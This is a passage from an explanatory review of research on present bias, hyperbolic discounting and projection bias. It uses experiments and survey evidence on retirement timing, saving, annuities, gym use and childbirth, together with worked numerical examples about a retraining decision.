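*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) is the largest comparison of such estimates. It covers 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a budget of money or work between two dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money. Cerrone and colleagues summarise the pooled results as showing little or no reliable present bias for money and a clear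 one for effort. Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. The difference between money and other rewards shrank when they corrected for this, so it is probably smaller than the published estimates suggest. In the money studies, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the supposedly immediate payment.

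### What people learn between the two dates

New information between the two dates may also explain the result of the snack experiment. In the previous section's example from Strack and Taubinsky, the healthy snack is better by 5 units on one day in five, and the unhealthy one is better by 1 unit on the other four. With one more assumption, the example reproduces Read and van Leeuwen's percentages.

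Suppose that 62 per cent of people already know in advance how they will feel on the day, and 38 per cent do not. Those who do not know all choose the healthy snack, as in the original example. Of those who know, one in five chooses it. The share who choose it in advance is therefore

0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.50

On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and only 20 per cent take the healthy snack. About 30 per cent of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way, even though everyone is time consistent.

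The explanation works only if people care five times as much about having fruit on the rare days they want it as about having chocolate on the other days. That difference seems large for a snack, but the experiment recorded only which snack people preferred, not how strongly, so it cannot rule the explanation out.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a similar result for choices along a scale, such as how much of a job to do on the first of two days. They assume that each person has a favourite division of the work and likes other divisions less the further they are from it. If someone plans to do half of the work on the first day, an observer who sees only that person's rankings can rule out time consistency only if the person always chooses to do more than half when the day comes, or always less. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study in which people's choices were this uniform.

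The same problem affects estimates of β. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a person who plans to split a job evenly between two days but, when the first day comes, does only 45 per cent of it on average. They assume that the burden of work grows with the square of the amount. If the difficulty of the two days varies independently and to the same extent, and the person learns about both on the first day, these choices imply a β of 0.82. If the second day is as hard as the first apart from a further random change, they imply a β of 0.93. If the person learns only about the first day, and a hard first day usually means an even harder second one, they imply a β of 1.53, which would be a bias towards the future.

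When they applied this reasoning to the data that Augenblick and colleagues collected on work, they found that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 was possible, even after leaving out the most extreme fifth of individual estimates. Lasting differences between people explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in how participants revised their plans. One change of plan is therefore very weak evidence about whether someone is present-biased.

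Researchers can avoid the problem with the fixed measure that Strack and Taubinsky recommend, by having people price their preference in money that they will receive or pay much later. Suppose that a week in advance someone would give up $1 of this money to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20 per cent chance that they would give up $5 for the healthy snack and an 80 per cent chance that they would give up $1 for the unhealthy one. On average the healthy snack is then worth

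0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20

more to them than the unhealthy one. For a time-consistent person with correct expectations, the advance price must equal the average price on the day. The fall from $1 to $0.20 is therefore evidence of inconsistency, even though the person's appetite varies.

Researchers can calculate β by comparing the payment people ask for in advance with the payment they ask for on the day of the work. Suppose a task causes an average burden of c and payment comes after the work. When both are still in the future, β reduces them equally, so the person asks for c. On the day, the burden counts in full but the payment is still multiplied by β, so the average price rises to c/β. If people ask for £7 in advance and an average of £10 on the day, β is 0.7.

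Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this approach in 2019 by asking people how much they would work at different wages. Cerrone and colleagues adapted it, so new information explains their result for work less easily than it explains the snack result. Money is a useful measure here, though a poor object of choice, because people do not have to consume it when they receive it.

We still cannot use prices to tell present bias from a mistaken forecast. Someone who regularly underestimates how tedious the typing will be asks for too little in advance and raises the price on the day, just as a present-biased person does. Strack and Taubinsky count such mistakes as departures from time consistency, because their definition requires correct expectations.

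### From a few weeks to five years

Cerrone and colleagues asked people to choose again after a day or two, Read and van Leeuwen after a week, Halevy after four or five weeks, and Harrison and colleagues after roughly a year at most, so none of these experiments covered a gap of five years.

If preferences are quasi-hyperbolic, a short experiment can be enough to detect a reversal, because the important change happens when a payment becomes immediate. A person with a β of 0.7 for money would want about $143 next week to give up $100 today, far above the $110 maximum on Halevy's lists. They would take every immediate payment, but would wait the extra week for more money if the earlier payment were a month away.

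A gradual fall in the discount rate is much harder to detect. The hyperbolic person in the retraining example has a k of 0.25 per year. If they treated payments as immediate consumption, they would need $100.48 next week instead of $100 today, and $100.47 in five weeks instead of $100 in four. Halevy's lists used steps of $1, too coarse to detect this difference, so he would have classified this person as time consistent. But this person agrees to retrain in five years and then refuses. Consistent choices over a month are therefore weak evidence that someone will keep to a plan for years.

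The present bias found for work also can't be applied directly to the retraining course. With a δ of 0.97, a person who treats the whole first year as immediate refuses to start the course now if their β is below about 0.86. The estimates of 0.70 to 0.79 fall below that threshold, but Cerrone and colleagues measured them by comparing one day with the next. As explained earlier, someone whose present lasts only a day would enrol, and would be tempted only to skip evening classes.

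Changes in people's lives also matter more over five years. On the loose count, 50 of Halevy's 117 students gave different answers about an immediate $100 when he asked again four weeks later. In the Danish experiment, the average discount rate fell by almost a third within about a year. The students became less patient, while the Danes became more patient. These experiments give no reason to assume that someone's answer about starting a course today will still be their answer in 2035.

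People may treat a decision about their career differently from one about a few dollars. Halevy's students wanted about 5.9 per cent extra to wait a week for $10, but only 3.7 per cent for $100. If patience keeps increasing with the stakes, experiments with small payments will overstate how impatient people are about retraining. But people cannot easily spread the loss of a year's pay over time, and in that respect it may be closer to the typing tasks than to a gift certificate.

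## Evidence from retirement, saving, health and other life choices

Decisions about retiring, saving and exercising unfold over years and involve far more than a few dollars. The best evidence would include a person's plan, what they later did, and what changed in between, but few studies have all three. Many compare younger people's plans with older people's actions, or ask people to remember what they once planned.

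People may break a plan because their circumstances have changed, so a broken plan isn't enough to show that their preferences are inconsistent. Ericson and Laibson suggest asking people in advance what they would want to choose on a later date under stated conditions, without binding them to the answer. Surveys of life choices usually ask only what people plan to do, so illness, a lost job or a change of heart can explain a broken plan as easily as discounting can.

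### Retirement plans in a German newspaper survey

In most pension systems, someone who retires early gains free time immediately but has a lower income for the rest of their life. A person who discounts hyperbolically may therefore plan at 45 to work until 66, but prefer at 62 to stop immediately. In *Inconsistent Retirement Timing* (2024), Merkle, Schreiber and Weber looked for this pattern in answers from 187 retired and 2,111 not-yet-retired readers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a large German newspaper.

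Participants made six hypothetical choices about a tax refund. Three were between a refund today and a larger one in ten months, at annual interest rates of 3.3, 11.3 and 31.3 per cent. The other three offered the same rates, but the refunds were 18 and 28 months away. Merkle and colleagues classed someone as time inconsistent if, at one or more rates, they took the immediate refund but chose to wait for the larger one when both were at least 18 months away. About 40 per cent of participants who had not yet retired and 35 per cent of retirees met this definition.

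These questions test stationarity, not time consistency, and they concern money, which is a poor measure of present bias. It is therefore safer to say only that the group gave mismatched answers, since the questions have not shown that their preferences are inconsistent over time.

Retirees with mismatched answers had stopped work about 1.75 years earlier than the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 3.3 years, because it comes from only 185 retirees. Only 14 gave mismatched answers at all three interest rates, and they had retired 3.8 years earlier. On average, the retirees answered the refund questions about five years after leaving work. Early retirement reduces a German pension, so retiring early may have led some of them to want the money immediately.

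Merkle and colleagues also asked the retirees what they would do if they could choose again. Of those with mismatched answers, 34 per cent would retire later, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. In a survey by AARP, an organisation for older people, 24 per cent of American retirees thought they had retired too early. In the German survey, people who described themselves as impatient had also retired earlier, but they were no more likely to regret it. Steady impatience would produce this pattern, because their earlier and later selves would agree.

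Regret shows that a later self disagrees with the decision, but not that an earlier self had planned something else. Nobody had recorded these retirees' plans. Some may have planned all along to stop at 61 and then found retirement duller or more expensive than they expected.

Among participants who had not yet retired, those with mismatched answers gave a planned retirement age that was about one month lower for each additional year of their current age. After adjustment for other differences between people, this decline was about twice as large as in the rest of the sample. Before age 50, the two groups had similar plans. People with mismatched answers planned to retire about 1.5 years earlier than the others between ages 51 and 55, and about 1.7 years earlier between 56 and 60.

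A gradual change like this fits hyperbolic discounting better than quasi-hyperbolic discounting, under which the plan should hold until retirement is immediate. But the survey compared people of different ages at a single time. In 2007 Germany decided to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, in steps that depend on year of birth. A 30-year-old therefore had good reason to expect a longer working life than a 58-year-old, even if neither would change their mind. This difference between generations, or cohort effect, can explain why older people planned to retire earlier. It does not so easily explain why the decline was steeper among people who gave mismatched answers, since the pension reform affected both groups.

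### Following the same people from year to year

To remove the cohort effect, Merkle and colleagues used SAVE, a German household survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. They compared each person's planned retirement age across the interviews from 2008 to 2011, after the pension reform, so year of birth could not explain any change. On average, people lowered their planned retirement age by about 0.1 years with each year that passed.

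SAVE contained no questions about time preference, so the researchers used smoking and frequent overdrafts as substitutes. Each year, smokers lowered their planned retirement age by about 0.2 years, and smokers over 50 by about 0.3. Non-smokers showed no clear change. People who often used an overdraft also lowered theirs faster than those who did not, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

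During those years 123 participants retired, 40 per cent of them at a younger age than they had planned a year earlier. The share was 30 per cent among non-smokers and 60 per cent among smokers. This is the closest the study comes to comparing plans with actions.

It is unclear how well smoking measures hyperbolic discounting. Several studies have linked the two, but one that Merkle and colleagues cite found only a slight difference between smokers and non-smokers, which could have been due to chance. Smokers are also less healthy, and poor health is a good reason to retire early. The researchers controlled for how people rated their health, how satisfied they were with it and whether they had had a long illness. They did not control for type of job, and smokers may more often do physical work that becomes harder with age. The panel is therefore much better for dealing with the cohort effect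 than for explaining why people changed their plans.

In *Retirement and commitments with present-biased preferences*, Bernasconi classifies people using data on their weight rather than questions about money. The data come from another German survey, in which people stated their ideal weight and predicted what they would weigh in a year. Interviewers recorded their weight a year later. Bernasconi counts people as naive if they expected to reach their ideal weight but ended up heavier, as fully sophisticated if they correctly predicted that they would miss it, and as time consistent if they expected to reach it and did.

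Naive people retired 1.6 years earlier than time-consistent people, and fully sophisticated people retired 1.9 years later than naive ones. The 1.6-year gap is close to the one Merkle and colleagues reported, although the measure is completely different. But the comparison covers only 232 people, and nearly all of them had retired before anyone asked about their weight. A wrong weight forecast may also come from a new medicine, an injury or ordinary optimism.

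### How the same discounting can delay retirement

Hyperbolic discounting need not lead to early retirement, because it also affects how much people save. Peter Diamond and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2003 how both effects can arise, using a model that Bernasconi extends. A person works in the first period of life, chooses between work and retirement in the second, and is retired in the third. Working in the second period takes an effort that costs 1 unit of utility. Let s be the person's savings when that period begins, as a multiple of what they could earn in it. Working raises the money available for the last two periods from s to s + 1. If the utility of spending is its natural logarithm, it gains the person

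ln((s + 1)/s)

units of utility in each of the two periods.

Suppose that β is 0.7 and δ is 1. In the first period, the effort and the gains all lie in the future, so β reduces them equally. The person plans to work if 2 × ln((s + 1)/s) is at least 1, which is true for savings of up to 1.54. In the second period, the effort and that period's gain count in full, but the third period's gain is still multiplied by 0.7. The person now works only if 1.7 × ln((s + 1)/s) is at least 1, which is true for savings of up to 1.25.

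With savings of 1.4, the extra spending is worth 1.08 units in the plan but only 0.92 when the time comes, so the person retires despite having planned to keep working.

Suppose someone with the same β of 0.7 plans to reach the second period with savings of 1.6 and retire then. They spend more than they intended and arrive with only 1.1. The extra spending that work would allow is now worth 1.10, so they keep working and retire later than planned. The effect of having less money outweighs the greater attraction of stopping immediately.

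Early retirement also requires a particular combination of circumstances in this model. Bernasconi's formula implies that a naive person who chooses their own savings and has a β of 0.7 breaks a plan to work only if they earn between about 2.86 and 2.95 times as much in the first period as they could in the second. Below that range they work as planned, and above it they had planned to retire anyway.

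In a three-period model, a person has little time to fall behind on saving. Findley and Caliendo (2014) instead model someone who starts work at 25, dies at 80 and continuously revises their plan, in *Time Inconsistency and Retirement Choice*. This person is naive and discounts hyperbolically, with a discount parameter k of 0.03 a year.

1. At 25 they plan to retire at 61 and to save enough to do so.
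2. They expect to follow this plan, but as each year arrives they spend more than they had intended.
3. With less saved than planned, they move the retirement date back and make a new plan, which they also fail to keep.
4. At 66, putting off retirement again is no longer worth the effort of working, and they stop.

The delay is about five years. It ranges from about four to six and a half years when Findley and Caliendo adjust the model so that people retire at other ages between 63 and 72.

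They then compare this person with someone who discounts at a constant rate of about 2.1 per cent and also retires at 66, as planned. The naive person starts saving 2.7 years earlier, has less than half as much debt at its peak, and reaches retirement with 97 per cent as much in savings. They save hard when young because they wrongly believe they will stop work at 61. Someone who repeatedly misses their own saving goals may therefore save about as much as someone who always follows their plans.

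Findley and Caliendo find that the same naive person would retire early if given, at every age, the savings they had originally planned to have. So whether such people retire early or late depends on how far their savings can fall behind their plans, which differs between countries. Merkle and colleagues point out that German workers must contribute a large share of their pay to the state pension, which provides about three-quarters of income in retirement. This limits how much they can undersave, and may be why early retirement is the stronger effect in the German data.

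In the United States, where private saving matters more, some workers have instead postponed their planned retirement. In a 2026 survey by the Employee Benefit Research Institute, nearly a quarter of workers had changed their target retirement age in 2025, and most of them had made it later. Findley and Caliendo's model would explain this, but so would high housing costs, which three in five workers in the same survey said were already making it harder to save.

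### Illness, lost jobs and remembered plans

In the EBRI survey, the median American worker expected to retire at 65, while the median retiree had stopped working at 62. These are different people, and the workers may also end up retiring at 62. But 46 per cent of the retirees said they had retired earlier than planned, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Retirement Confidence Among Workers, Retirees Slips to Lowest Point* (2026). The most common reason, given by 41 per cent, was a health problem or disability. Miami Herald's *Retirement planning can't protect you from the most common exit* (2026) reports that three in four of the early retirements were involuntary.

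Another American survey, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Why many Americans don't retire on their own terms*, had similar results. More than half of those who had retired earlier than intended cited job-related reasons, and a third mentioned their health. Only 14 per cent had stopped because they had saved enough. If people retire early because a factory closes or they have a stroke, their change of plan isn't evidence about how they discount the future.

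However, the reasons people give may make early retirement look more involuntary than it is. *What Derails a Planned Retirement Date*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study that used a survey of older workers to compare the known causes statistically. Poor health mattered most, followed by layoffs and a spouse's early retirement. But without the measured shocks, the share retiring earlier than planned would have fallen only from 37 to 27 per cent, so the shocks explain about a quarter of early retirements. Some of the others could be due to illnesses or money troubles that the survey missed, or to people disliking their jobs.

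Present bias could contribute to the unexplained part, but the figures don't measure how much. It could also contribute to the explained part. For example, if two workers develop the same bad back, the one more tempted by immediate rest may be the only one to leave.

Surveys that ask retirees about their former plans have a further weakness, because people may misremember those plans. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, had university students choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones in two sessions. In the second session, the earlier reward was available immediately. In a third session, the researchers asked the students to recall what they had chosen in one of the first two.

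Students with present bias remembered their choices less accurately than time-consistent students when an immediate reward had been available. Their mistakes were consistent with a tendency to recall their behaviour as more virtuous than it was. Bakó and colleagues also consider that the measure of present bias may instead reflect some students' generally imprecise thinking, which would make them both choose and remember erratically.

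If retirees misremember in the same way, someone who always intended to stop at 62 may later say they had planned on 65. Broken plans would then seem more common than they were, especially among people with present bias. A classroom experiment about small rewards cannot show how large the effect is after twenty years, but it is a good reason to give more weight to SAVE, which recorded plans beforehand, than to surveys that rely on memory.

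### A lump sum or an income for life

Many people must also decide at retirement whether to take their pension savings as a lump sum or as an annuity, which pays an income until they die. An annuity protects them from outliving their money, but many prefer the lump sum even when an annuity looks better on economic grounds. Economists call this the annuity puzzle.

Hyperbolic discounting offers one solution. Suppose someone whose discount parameter k is 0.05 a year can choose at retirement between spending a lump sum at once, for 150 units of utility, and receiving 10 units a year for 20 years from an annuity. Twenty years before retirement, they value the lump sum at 75 units and the annuity at 82, so they plan to take the annuity. On the day they retire, they value the lump sum at 150 units and the annuity at only 141, so they take the lump sum instead.

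In a large online survey, Schreiber and Weber (2016), *Time inconsistent preferences and the annuitization decision*, found that older people were more inclined than younger people to take a lump sum rather than an annuity. The gap between older and younger people was considerably larger among participants who gave inconsistent answers to simple questions about time preference.

But Schreiber and Weber asked everyone to predict what they would choose at retirement, so their result compares the plans of people of different ages, not one person's plan with that person's later decision. A 60-year-old also knows much more than a 30-year-old about their health, their other income and whether they want to leave money to their children. Older people may prefer the lump sum for those reasons, although it is less obvious why the age difference would then be larger among people who answer inconsistently.

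Chen, Haberman and Thomas (2017), in *Why the deferred annuity makes sense*, list many other solutions that economists have proposed to the puzzle. Annuities may be expensive, and people may want to leave an inheritance or keep money available for medical bills. Those with a state pension already have an income for life, and couples can share the risk of living a long time. How a pension company describes the options can also matter.

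Records of real choices support some of these explanations. Buetler and Teppa (2005), in *Should You Take a Lump-Sum or Annuitize?*, studied people retiring from Swiss pension funds and found that most took their fund's standard option. People with small pension savings were more likely to take the lump sum. An annuity from such savings would pay very little each month, so convenience could explain this choice without present bias.

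Goossens, Knoef and Ponds (2022), in *Can Estimated Risk and Time Preferences Explain Real-life Financial Choices?*, compared the time preferences of members of a large Dutch pension fund with their real decisions. The fund let retirees take higher payments for the first few years in return for lower ones for the rest of their lives. Members who seemed impatient or present-biased in hypothetical choices took the higher early payments more often.

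Goossens and colleagues measured present bias by asking people how much they would want in a year instead of €800 now. They also had people divide €10,000 between a payment in one year and another ten years after that. The median β was 0.84 and the median discount rate was 1.1 per cent a year. These long delays make the study more relevant to retirement than experiments lasting a few weeks. Measured preferences were related to what people chose, but nobody had asked the retirees years earlier which payments they intended to take. Someone who had always wanted to travel in their sixties, for example, would be following their plan by taking the higher early payments.

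### Saving more from next month

In saving, the gap between intention and action can appear within months. In *Defined Contribution Pensions* (2002), James Choi and colleagues surveyed employees of an American company and checked their answers against the company's pension records. Of every 100 employees, 68 thought they were saving too little, and 24 planned to raise their contributions within the next two months. Four months later, only three of the 24 had done so.

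Four months is too short for illness or a lost job to have stopped most of the other 21. Lack of money is a better explanation, since some may have had nothing to spare each month. But those people already knew their pay and rent when they stated the plan, so they must at least have been too optimistic about their spending. Present bias would explain the delay just as it explains putting off retraining, because the cut in take-home pay would start soon whenever they acted. Some people probably just forgot, or never found the form. Forgetting and temptation would look the same in the records, and only sending people a reminder would distinguish them.

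People also fail to continue saving once they have started. Merkle and colleagues mention a study of German brokerage clients in which smokers were more likely than others to sign up for a savings plan but less likely to keep it going. The smokers may have known they would be tempted to spend and hoped the plan would stop them. But if their incomes were lower or less steady, they might have stopped paying because they needed the money.

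### Gyms, diets and childbirth

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the attendance records of American health club members. As Merkle and colleagues summarise the findings, most members plan to go regularly when they sign the contract but then go much less often. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17. They could have paid $10 per visit with a ten-visit pass.

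The flat fee saves money only for someone who goes at least seven times a month. Choosing it is better evidence that a member planned to go that often than a survey answer would be, because members lost money by being wrong. Illness or a busy month at work can explain why one member stayed away, but not why members as a group went far less often than they needed to for the fee to save them money. People who forecast correctly would have allowed for the usual number of such interruptions.

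There is more than one possible explanation for this. Members may have underestimated their future reluctance, as naive present-biased people do, or they may have overestimated how much free time they would have or how much they would enjoy exercise. Some may have been sophisticated, choosing a flat fee because it makes each extra visit free and so harder to skip. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) later found that students also overestimated how often they would go to a gym, which fits naivety better than sophistication.

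Bernasconi's data allow a similar comparison for body weight. Of the 1,155 people in the study, 59 per cent weighed more than they had predicted a year earlier. This overstates how common such mistakes are, because the classification has no category for people who weighed less than they had predicted. The classification also does not distinguish people who gave in to temptation from those who expected too much of a diet they followed faithfully.

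Plans about pain relief in childbirth can change within hours. In a 1984 study mentioned in the previous section, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia roughly a month before they gave birth, during labour, and a month afterwards. Beforehand and in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, their preferences shifted towards avoiding the pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to do without anaesthesia next time.

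The women's return to their original preference suggests that the pain changed what they wanted for a while. Someone who has never given birth cannot know how much it will hurt, but if the women had changed their minds during labour only because they learned this, they should have wanted anaesthesia for the next birth too, unless they had already forgotten how bad it was.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce the same sequence, since relief is immediate during active labour and distant before and after it. But the discounting would have to be extremely steep, because the women still preferred to go without anaesthesia in early labour, when the worst pain was only hours away. Discounting that steep would leave almost no concern for anything a year away, as in the earlier example of the massages. It seems more likely that people find it hard to imagine severe pain while they are not feeling it.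 In that case the mistake was the plan to go without anaesthesia, whereas if the women discounted too steeply, the mistake was requesting it during labour.

### Education, children and changes of career

Students who drop out of a course and couples who have fewer children than they intended have also departed from a plan. Long-running surveys often record both the intention and the outcome, but they rarely measure the same people's time preferences. Without that measure, it is hard to separate the effect of discounting from the effects of other things that happen over ten or twenty years.

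New information is especially important in education. Students learn from their first exam results how likely they are to finish and how hard they will have to work. A student who leaves after failing three exams may be doing what they would have chosen from the start if they had known this. Lack of money can also make students leave without any present bias. Present bias would be a more convincing explanation if students with good marks and enough money left just before a difficult term and soon wished they had stayed.

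A couple may want children but prefer to start next year, because the sleepless nights come before the rewards. They could keep putting it off, like the person who always means to retrain, but they will eventually be too old. People also delay because they have not found a partner, cannot afford a larger home or are waiting for a secure job, and others try for years without success. All of these people can end up with the same number of children, so that number alone does not show who was procrastinating.

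Researchers have hardly begun to compare people's plans with their later decisions for choices such as changing career, moving abroad or arranging care for old age. People make these choices only once or twice in a lifetime, and often have no contract or pension record that dates the original plan. A study of retraining would need to ask people whether they would start now and whether they would start in five years, record the conditions they attached to each answer, and ask them again five years later. Nobody appears to have done this for such a large decision, so the prediction that hyperbolic discounters will plan to retrain in five years and then refuse when the time comes remains untested.

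## How people misjudge their future time, tastes and values

Someone who doesn't discount the future at all can still agree today to retrain in five years and then refuse when the time comes, if they misjudge what their life will be like then. Because they give every date full weight, the retraining course, with a cost of 10 units and a benefit of 12, is worth +2 to them whenever it starts, provided they predict both correctly.

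### Expecting more spare time

Slack is the time, money or other resource that a person has left over for something new. In *Resource slack and propensity to discount delayed investments of time versus money*, Zauberman and Lynch (2005) argued that people expect to have more slack in the future than they have now, and that this expectation is stronger for time than for money. They explain in *It's About Time*, a Scripps Howard news report on the research, that income and bills stay fairly constant unless someone changes jobs or starts a family, but that time is harder to forecast because people forget how many small things fill up a day.

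The parent with a small child was right to expect the burden of the course to be 15 units now but only 10 in five years. Suppose a busy person who doesn't discount the future makes the same forecast but is wrong. The course is worth −3 to them now and seems to be worth +2 in five years, so they refuse a place now and accept the later one. If they are just as busy in 2035, the course is again worth −3 and they refuse it, perhaps while expecting to be free in 2040. Someone who discounts hyperbolically would give the same three answers.

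Kim and Zauberman (2009) list expected changes in slack among the explanations for hyperbolic discounting. Putting off tasks that take time more readily than payments of money would fit this explanation, but it would also fit present bias, as the experiments on typing tasks showed. Better evidence would come from people who expect to be busier later. If changes in slack are the cause, a teacher in July who expects a hectic September should want to do a dull job at once, whereas present bias would give them no reason to hurry.

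To show that people are wrong to expect more free time, researchers need to ask them again on the later date how much they have.

People may also misjudge the length of the wait. *Time Perception and Retirement Saving* treats this as a separate reason why people discount later payments. Suppose a delay of t years feels ln(1 + kt) units long, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. With k = 0.25, the sixth year feels less than half as long as the first. If the person discounts felt time at a constant rate of 1 per unit, the weight on an outcome is

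e^(−ln(1 + kt)) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic function again. One way to check for this mistake is to describe each option by its date instead of its delay. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2025) reports that experiments have found less present bias when options are described this way.

### Projecting present tastes onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), describe a mistake about tastes. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. Let u(c, s) be the utility of an experience c to someone in state s, where the state might be hunger, fear or a habit. The person predicts

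(1 − α) × u(c, future state) + α × u(c, present state)

The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the forecast is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose that giving a talk costs someone 20 units if they have stage fright and only 2 if they are calm, and that it brings them 12 units of satisfaction afterwards. Their α is one half. If the organiser asks them to go on stage in ten minutes, they are immediately frightened, value the talk at −8 and refuse. If the organiser asks about a talk in five years, they are calm. They know they will be nervous on the day, but predict a cost of

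0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11

The talk now seems to be worth +1, and they accept. On the day it is worth −8.

Frederick and colleagues note that closeness in time is one of the cues that can trigger hunger, craving and similar states, so they consider these states a rival explanation for preference reversals usually attributed to hyperbolic discounting. They add that people in such a state overestimate how long it will last, while calm people underestimate how strongly it will affect them.

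Projection bias can also hide a disagreement with the future self. Suppose that attending evening classes has a disutility of 10 units for a 30-year-old, but will have a disutility of 13 when they are 35 and prefer quiet evenings. The course's net value is +2 now and will be −1 then. With an α of one half, they predict a future disutility of 11.5 and a net value of +0.5, so they accept both the current place and the one for 2035, then refuse the second when 2035 arrives. With an accurate forecast, they would have refused the later place from the start.

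### Evidence for projection bias

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments with coffee mugs. People usually want more money to give up a mug they own than they would pay to get one. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners asked for $6.37 on average and non-owners offered $1.85. The experimenters then paid people for guessing the other group's price correctly. Non-owners guessed that owners would ask for $4.39, and owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93. Both groups' guesses moved only a little over halfway from their own price to the other group's. If prices are taken as a measure of utility, the formula gives an α of 0.44 for the first guess and 0.46 for the second.

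In an experiment by Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, students underestimated how much they themselves would ask for a mug once they owned it. They saw the mug, imagined owning it and stated the price at which they would sell. According to the working-paper version by Loewenstein and colleagues, 14 students at one university predicted $3.73 on average but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. At a second university, 22 students predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Hunger also affects what people choose for later. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack study, 42 per cent of hungry people chose junk food for a time when they would be full, compared with 26 per cent of people who were already full.

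Forecasts about illness matter more for a distant self, but they are harder to interpret. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The healthy people may have underestimated how well they would adapt, or patients may use the scale differently, rating a life highly if it is good compared with other patients' lives. Loewenstein and colleagues take this objection seriously, but point out that healthy people's predictions move closer to patients' ratings when researchers prompt them to think about adaptation. That would be unlikely if the two groups differed only in how they read the scale.

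Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested the idea on real purchases of cold-weather clothing and equipment. They estimate that a temperature 30°F lower on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent. Buyers who overestimate how often they will want a coat have a reason to send it back when the weather improves. If the cold only reminded people that they needed a coat, that would explain more orders but not more returns.

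Evidence from car sales is less clear. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a working paper based on more than forty million vehicle transactions, reports that sales of convertibles and four-wheel drives depend heavily on the weather on the day of purchase. The published version, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), considers two explanations. Buyers may project today's enjoyment of the sun onto the coming years (projection bias), or sunshine may just draw their attention to the folding roof.

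Moods that vary from day to day are especially likely to make people overcommit. Loewenstein and colleagues show that someone with a single chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. Someone with many chances needs only one unusually keen day to buy, and undoing the purchase is harder. Similarly, if a course is a bad idea but seems attractive on one day in twenty, and enrolment is open for thirty days, it has a 79 per cent chance of seeming attractive on at least one of them.

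Projection bias may also affect retirement. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, people get used to spending more but fail to foresee how strong the habit will become. Money then matters more to them than they had expected, so they may postpone retirement. Findley and Caliendo's naive saver also retires late, but because of discounting. German workers in the SAVE survey moved their planned retirement earlier, so if projection bias affected them, something else outweighed it.

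In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin measured present bias and projection bias in the same 100 people, who chose how much transcription to do at various wages over seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for any later date, which gave a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also chose 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they decided just after a work session rather than just before it. Tiredness or boredom that people project onto later dates can explain this second difference, but present bias cannot if the delay before the work is the same in both cases.

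*Times Are Changing* (2022) randomly assigned people to make their choices in different states, with the same delays to the work. The time preference inferred from their choices differed by up to 44 per cent between states, and the state affected choices more than discounting did. Experience with the task reduced the effect. An estimate of present bias (β) from a single sitting may therefore include some projection bias.

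### Expecting one's values to stay the same

In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. People reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, predicted how much they would change in the next ten, or did both. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

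The belief affected how much people would pay for concerts. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favourite musician perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite from ten years ago perform now. If tastes in music change as much in the next decade as in the last, $129 is too high.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the main comparison relies on people's memories of their earlier selves instead of data on how much they had changed. If people exaggerate their past changes, their predictions of modest change may be accurate and their memories mistaken. To settle this, researchers would need to record people's predictions and measure their values both at the time and ten years later.

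The science writer David Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who argued that people can expect to change overall without being able to name any particular change. Suppose that each of five tastes, in food, music, hobbies, friends and holidays, has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet on average two of the five will change, and the chance that at least one will is 92 per cent. A person who predicts no change in each of the five is therefore not making a mistake. In Ellenberg's view, only the questions about personality made a fair comparison.

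SciTechDaily mentions a third explanation, that people are merely reluctant to predict what they cannot know. But the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven notes that people do not hold the same belief about others, and Gülüm Taş and colleagues cite experiments in which people expected other people's preferences to change more than their own. A general reluctance to predict should affect forecasts about other people at least as much. This evidence makes the third explanation less convincing, but it does not answer Jarrett's objection.

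Even a modest mistake about values can matter for a binding plan. Suppose that someone who stops caring about their new career would get only 6 units from the course instead of 12. If the chance of this within five years is p, the later course is worth

−10 + 12(1 − p) + 6p = 2 − 6p

A person should refuse a binding place if the chance that their values will change is more than one third. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent values the place at +1.4, but if the true chance is 40 per cent, it is worth −0.4. Which self should decide once the values have changed is a separate question.

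### Picturing the purpose but not the details

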